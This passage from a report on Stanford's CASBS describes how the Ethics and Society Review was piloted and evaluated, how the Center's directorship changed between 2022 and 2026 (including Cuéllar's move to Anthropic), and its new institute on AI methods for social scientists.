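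Some of the promises were also modest. One team wanted to develop noninvasive ways of sensing stress at work, and said only that it would take privacy and user control seriously. The panel asked for specific features. The researchers explained how they would protect the data but not what would happen once someone sold the technology. In the end the panel accepted their promise to describe the privacy features, and why they matter, in every paper from the project.

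### A tool for predicting toxicity

Levi and six colleagues described one project in a letter to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research (Stanford HAI, 2024). The project's researchers wanted to build an algorithm that predicts whether new chemicals are toxic. Examples in the instructions for the ethics statement helped them see that someone could use the same tool to find harmful substances. They promised to publicize its proper uses and monitor how people used it.

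The panel thought this would not be enough because the tool would be so attractive to malicious users, and it encouraged the researchers to go further. They consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. Two Stanford chemists, Sadasivan Shankar and Richard Zare, called for action on the problem in *The Perils of Machine Learning in Designing New Chemicals and Materials* (2022). The team then voluntarily returned to the ESR to ask for help.

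The ESR had no ready answer either. Magnus recalled in Stanford HAI's *Managing Risks in AI-Powered Biomedical Research* (2025) that researchers were asking how to prevent misuse and "had no idea of what to do." He, Levi and Satz worked with a large group on a framework, which Trotsyuk, Waeiss and colleagues (2024) published as *Toward a framework for risk mitigation of potential misuse of artificial intelligence*. It recommends measures such as restricting access to a model and checking its training data, as well as ways to halt a project whose risks outweigh its benefits.

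The case is good evidence that the review can raise a question the researchers would not have pursued as far on their own. General advice came more than two years after the chemists' appeal. Levi and her co-signers did not say which safeguards the toxicity project adopted.

### The first-year evaluation

In its first year the ESR reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. The panel asked the researchers on all six large projects and ten of the seed projects to respond to its concerns. It eventually supported all 41, although at least one panelist had wanted to veto several. The exchanges may have fixed the problems, or the panel may have set a low bar, and the approval rate doesn't show which.

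The evaluators surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 seed grants and received answers from 23 projects. All 26 respondents were willing to go through the review again (95% confidence interval, 87% to 100%), although Bernstein had expected complaints about red tape. This count includes about eight people who said they would do so only if they had to.

Fifty-eight percent said the review had influenced the design of their project. The interval runs from 37% to 77%, so the true share could be well under half. Among those the panel had asked to respond, the figure was 67%, but this was four people out of six.

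In interviews, however, only four of 16 researchers could name a concrete change they had made, and two of those changes were significant. Another six expected the review to shape projects that had barely started. Sarah Billington, a civil engineer, was designing buildings that sense how their occupants are doing. The panel feared that employers would use the sensors to monitor staff, a possibility her team had not thoroughly considered. The team expanded its research on privacy and began looking at new ways to make the data anonymous, according to Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI's Negative Impact* (2021).

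The panel's written comments are firmer evidence because they don't depend on what researchers remembered or wanted to say. For 26 of the 35 seed projects, panelists raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned, most often harm to a particular group. They suggested a specific way to reduce a risk for only six. This fits the applicants' main complaint that they wanted more help judging how serious a problem was and what to do about it.

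None of this shows that the ESR prevented any harm. The claims about influence are the researchers' own, and nobody compared them with similar researchers who had skipped the review. The evaluators acknowledged that nobody had measured the respondents' attitudes beforehand and that a few had applied to HAI partly because it had an ethics review. 73% of respondents thought the review had made public criticism of a project less likely, but a project can avoid criticism and still cause harm. To find out, someone would have to follow the projects for years after their funding ended.

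Bernstein and colleagues planned to check on the commitments through researchers' annual reports to HAI. The current seed grant rules require a final report on findings, impact, future plans and publications but don't mention the promised safeguards.

### Workload and spread

One objection is that professors don't have time for this. Magnus said that reviewing 35 or 40 proposals was one thing and reviewing 400 or 4,000 "quite another." The authors proposed that staff, postdoctoral researchers or graduate students sort the proposals first, since many carry little risk, and estimated that this would halve the number that faculty had to read. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes a similar method in the ethics review for the European Union's Horizon 2020 research program, where European Research Council staff checked proposals that raised no immediate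 concerns before outside experts saw any of them. Levi also wanted to avoid asking too much of professors' time, and by 2021–22 the ESR panel included two staff members alongside seven professors.

Applicants found a one-page statement reasonable, but nearly all interviewees said they wouldn't have time for a heavier process. This is hard to reconcile with their wish for more guidance. The compromise was to add to the instructions a list of common risks, with examples of how to deal with them.

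Academic freedom also becomes a harder issue as the ESR grows. The authors replied that researchers whom the ESR turns down can look for money elsewhere. This is a fair answer while only one institute at one university uses the process, but it gets weaker with every funder that adopts it, as they partly conceded. They suggested publishing clear principles for the panel's decisions and choosing respected faculty from many fields to serve on it. They also called it an obvious limitation that community members had not helped design the process.

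By November 2024, the ESR had reviewed over 160 proposals from more than 250 researchers, covering over $67 million in funding. That is roughly 35 proposals a year, about the same pace as the pilot. Bias came up in 80% of HAI's projects, deliberate misuse in 61%, worsening inequality in 60%, privacy in 45% and errors by the tool itself in 34%. These were concerns people raised about the proposals, not harms that later occurred.

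In the same letter, Levi and her colleagues urged the NSF to build similar questions into its own process by asking applicants, who already explain how their work could benefit society, to explain how it could do harm as well. They suggested that the agency could add one or two reviewers to its existing panels, which they thought might take less time than setting up a separate board.

The ESR is still running at Stanford. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, which offered about 25 grants of up to $75,000, required a one-page statement with every proposal due in August 2026. HAI now lists the review's recommendations among its selection criteria. During the pilot, one engineer worried that funding decisions would become a mixture of scientific merit and "societal good." This criterion is a step in that direction, though HAI doesn't say how much weight the recommendations carry.

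The ESR has spread much less than its founders hoped. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported its expansion, according to CASBS's *A Model for Reducing the Societal Harms of Research* (2022). The Stanford Daily later reported that researchers had asked the board for informal reviews, that the process had begun to expand beyond HAI, and that students in a design course were taking part in a mock version. When Levi and her colleagues wrote to the NSF in 2024, they named no other university that had adopted the ESR, though they had good reason to mention any that had.

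## The Center's directors after Levi, 2022 to 2026

Levi stepped down at the end of August 2022, after more than eight years as director. The next permanent director left for another job before finishing her second year, and the one after that left within six weeks. Social Science Space's *Cuéllar Leaving Newly Begun Post at CASBS for Global Policy Role* (2026) described the period as "a topsy-turvey few years at the top."

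| Director | Position | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Woody Powell | Interim | September 1, 2022, to August 2023 |
| Sarah Soule | Permanent | September 1, 2023, to June 15, 2025 |
| Lara Tiedens | Interim | June 2025 to July 2026 |
| Tino Cuéllar | Permanent | July to August 10, 2026 |
| Lara Tiedens | Interim, then permanent from September 1, 2026 | August 2026 to the present |

### Powell and Soule

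Powell, the sociologist who had helped lead Levi's original group on work, took over for one year while a committee looked for a permanent director. He had been a fellow twice, and since 2016 he had run a summer institute at the Center on how organizations work. When he was appointed, the institute had trained more than sixty doctoral students and young professors, according to CASBS (2022). He praised Levi for "reinvigorating and reimagining CASBS while retaining its best features," and the two planned to spend the summer on the handover.

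Powell kept Levi's programs going. When CASBS named his successor in February 2023, it still called the moral political economy program its flagship and was still coordinating the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) for Stanford. It also listed a project called Towards a Theory of AI Practice, which had published a paper on "hybrid intelligence," and an Institute on Diversity that would meet for the first time that summer.

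Sarah Soule, a Stanford sociologist who studies organizations and social movements, succeeded him. She came from the university's business school, where she had led the work on diversity and inclusion, and she promised to bring the same "deep resolve" to the Center. At her welcome reception she added a second priority, "radical collaboration." CASBS reported her argument that problems such as war, climate change and political polarization needed networks of researchers and practitioners from every discipline and sector. Levi had made much the same case for teams in 2014.

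Soule's term was meant to last five years, but she left after less than two to become dean of the business school. Social Science Space's *CASBS Names Lara Tiedens Interim Director* (2025) summarized her farewell message, in which she said she had strengthened the Center's engagement with its fellows and formed partnerships with other parts of Stanford, including a women's leadership lab and the school of sustainability. She had also experimented with hosting projects led by Stanford faculty and former fellows, who paid for their own workshops.

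With that last change, Soule's visitors brought their own money and mainly needed somewhere to meet, whereas Levi had raised outside grants for the Center's projects. A new building that opened in late 2023 gave the Center more room for these visitors. Levi had been planning a building for group work since at least 2019. The Center has since named a meeting room after her and held a public talk there in May 2026, according to Stanford University's events calendar.

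### What Tiedens added

Lara Tiedens, a social psychologist, taught at Stanford's business school for 18 years and then became president of Scripps College in California. She had been a fellow at the Center in 2008–09 and had sat on its board since 2023. Although she was appointed interim director for only one year, she started three programs in that time.

Tiedens made "practitioner fellows" a regular category with its own application. These are people such as journalists, consultants and public servants who use behavioral science in their work. Levi's fellows in 2017–18 had included a journalist and a former head of DARPA, but the Berggruen Institute had paid for them as part of its own program. According to CASBS's *Practitioner Fellowship*, practitioners can stay for a full academic year or half of one, and must be at the Center at least three days a week, attend the seminars and give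 a talk on how social science informs their work.

Four practitioners came in the first year and five in the second, when three times as many people applied. Tiedens (2026), in *Director's Message, Spring 2026*, called the first group "active and valued members of the community," but gave no example of work that came out of it. The Center offers practitioners only small stipends, and considers housing support only for people moving from more than 15 miles away, so most will need an employer or savings to support them, much as the academic fellows rely on sabbatical pay.

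Her second program, CASBS Convenes, invites scholars, companies and others to propose interdisciplinary gatherings at the Center. In the spring of 2026, groups discussed public funding for science and its relationship to democracy, how beliefs form and change, how to rebuild federal data on human rights and conflicts, and the psychological harm that relationships with chatbots might cause. The meetings last one to several days, and the organizers don't have to form a lasting research group. They are easier to start than Levi's projects, which ran for years, but give people from different fields much less time to learn to work together. The third program, a summer institute on AI methods, is the most closely tied to technology.

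Tiedens also revived part of the Center's old nomination system. In *Director's Message, Fall 2025*, Tiedens (2025) said that the Center had asked former fellows to recommend candidates and had then encouraged them to apply. The open call continued, so unknown candidates could still get in, but anyone with a friend among the former fellows was more likely to hear from the Center.

The traditional fellowship continued through these changes. The class had 37 fellows in 2023–24, 33 in 2025–26 and 40 in 2026–27, according to Social Science Space's *CASBS*. The last figure returned the class to the size Levi had aimed for. Outside organizations still pay for some of the places. CASBS reported that partners in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore each funded one in 2026–27, and that a Swedish foundation that signed an agreement in 2023 funded another. The three Asian partners had all begun sending fellows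 while Levi was director. In 2016 much of the outside money was for particular subjects, such as philosophy or cybersecurity, but these newer partnerships mostly tie a place to a country or university.

### Cuéllar's six weeks

In January 2026 the Center announced that Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar would become its permanent director that summer. He had taken part in Levi's project on work while a justice of the California Supreme Court, and he chaired the Center's board from 2016 to 2021. He had also directed the Stanford Cyber Initiative, which helped pay for that project. Since 2021 he had led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank. He was to run the Knight-Hennessy Scholars, Stanford's graduate scholarship program, while directing the Center.

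Cuéllar said he wanted to connect "curiosity-driven research to the most daunting and complex problems," and to bring the Center's model "fully into the 21st century." His examples were how to make democracy more resilient and how a world with weakening social and political ties could stay connected. The comments on AI in CASBS's *Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to return to Stanford* came from the board chair, Abby Smith Rumsey. She said Cuéllar had a clear vision of how the social sciences would engage with AI and bioengineering, technologies she thought challenged "the very notion of the human." Her description fit his background, since he had helped lead a state working group on advanced AI. The group's 2025 report informed SB 53, a California law that sets safety and reporting requirements for AI developers. Neither Cuéllar nor Rumsey described a specific research program on AI.

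The same month, Cuéllar joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. The trust selects members of Anthropic's board and advises the company on increasing the benefits of AI and reducing its risks. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, and trustees have no financial stake in it, according to Anthropic (2026). Anthropic announced his appointment on January 21 and mentioned his coming move to the Center, months before he started there.

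He took over in July. On August 4, Anthropic named him its first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy and relations with governments. He left the Center and the scholarship program effective August 10, before his first class of fellows had arrived. He also gave up his seat on the trust and took leave from Stanford Law School.

"This change comes as a surprise to all of us," Rumsey said, "especially given the very short tenure as CASBS director." She wished him well, called him a close friend of the Center and said she expected him to keep contributing to it. The board and the university began looking for a new director.

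Cuéllar said in Anthropic's announcement that democracies must set the terms on which AI advances, and that there was "no more consequential place" to work on this than Anthropic. He did not mention the Center.

The published reactions were friendly but focused on Cuéllar's suitability for the new job. Anthropic was then in a court fight with the Pentagon, which had blacklisted its technology, and the Trump administration had temporarily stopped it from selling its most advanced models to foreigners. Oren Cass, the founder of a conservative think tank and a friend of Cuéllar's, predicted that he would be "open-minded" toward the administration (Dastin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*, Reuters). Tani Cantil-Sakauye, the former chief justice of California, called him "a problem solver and a peace maker" (*Former Justice Cuellar joins Anthropic as global affairs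 chief*, Daily Journal, 2026). Neither discussed what his departure meant for the Center. The trust added the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

Tiedens filled in again, and on September 1 she began a five-year term as permanent director (CASBS 2026). Cuéllar had not been in office long enough to change much. The practitioner fellowships, which he had been expected to continue, went ahead under Tiedens, who had created them.

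### AI as a subject and as a tool

Social scientists can study AI's effects on society, such as whether chatbots make lonely people lonelier. They can also use AI as a tool to study something else, such as politics, by having a language model sort a century of political speeches by topic. Levi's main projects on technology, including the piecework paper and the ESR, were of the first kind.

The summer institute that Tiedens started is mainly of the second kind. The Institute on AI Methods for Social Scientists met from July 26 to 31, 2026, during Cuéllar's directorship. Tiedens ran it with Noshir Contractor, a Northwestern University professor who had been a fellow that year. More than 300 people applied for 22 places. The Center gave preference to postdoctoral researchers and untenured professors. Applicants didn't need experience with AI or programming, but they had to explain in up to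 two pages how they hoped to use AI in their research.

CASBS's *Call for Applications 2026* (2026) set out five topics. Participants would learn to use AI at every stage of a project, from choosing a question to publishing the results. They would also learn to use it to analyze text and social networks, to analyze other kinds of data beyond language, and to include AI in experiments, for example by having people talk to a chatbot. The last topic, "AI replacing humans," covered building simulated people and testing how a population might respond to a policy.

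The experiments with chatbots blur the distinction, since they can show both how people behave around AI and how they behave in general. Researchers can question simulated people cheaply and in large numbers, but the answers are useful only if real people would have answered the same way. Such a study may also have no human subjects for an ethics board to protect, which is the gap the ESR was designed to fill. The call promised "a frank discussion" of the pitfalls at each stage of research, but it didn't list AI's effects on work or democracy as a topic.

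The Center began holding summer institutes in 1977. Most of the early ones lasted six weeks, and from 2007 they typically lasted two, according to CASBS's *Summer institutes help build and push fields*. This institute lasted less than a week. Only weeks after it ended, Stanford University's *Lara Tiedens appointed as CASBS director* said it had "already spurred multiple interdisciplinary projects," but named none of them.

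The Center still addresses the effects of AI. It held the workshop on chatbot relationships, and when Tiedens became permanent director she named "the shifting relations between humans and machines" as one of the problems the Center should help people understand. Individual fellows are also free to choose their own topics. But the Center's organized programs have given more attention to AI as a tool, with a new institute that had close to twenty presenters, than to its effects, which were the subject of one workshop. Tiedens's recent research on whether AI can diagnose social relationships and group dynamics is closer to the institute's approach.

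### Levi and her projects since 2022

Levi remains at Stanford as a professor emerita of political science. CDDRL's *Margaret Levi*, a profile from the university's center on democracy and development, also lists her as a faculty fellow at CASBS and a senior fellow at two other institutes, one for international studies and one for the environment. She co-directs the Stanford Ethics, Society and Technology Hub. Her writing since 2022 has continued two of the projects she led at the Center, through the 2023 *Daedalus* issue on moral political economy and the 2024 work on AI misuse and ethics review.

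The project on work ended in 2018, while Levi was still director. The Mindset Scholars Network, which predated her, had already left by then; the Center dates its time there to 2013–17. The moral political economy program was still active at the Center in early 2023, but Tiedens mentioned it in neither of her messages to the Center's supporters. This doesn't prove that the program has closed, though a flagship program would normally appear in such a letter.

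The Center was also still coordinating the ESR in early 2023, but Tiedens did not include it in her accounts of the Center's work in 2025 and 2026. Whether the review continues now depends more on Stanford HAI, which requires it for grants, than on the Center's director.

In 2026 the Center still hosted research projects like these. It called the Stanford professors who led them "faculty fellows" and the scholars from elsewhere who did so "research affiliates." Levi is a faculty fellow, as Powell was before he became director.
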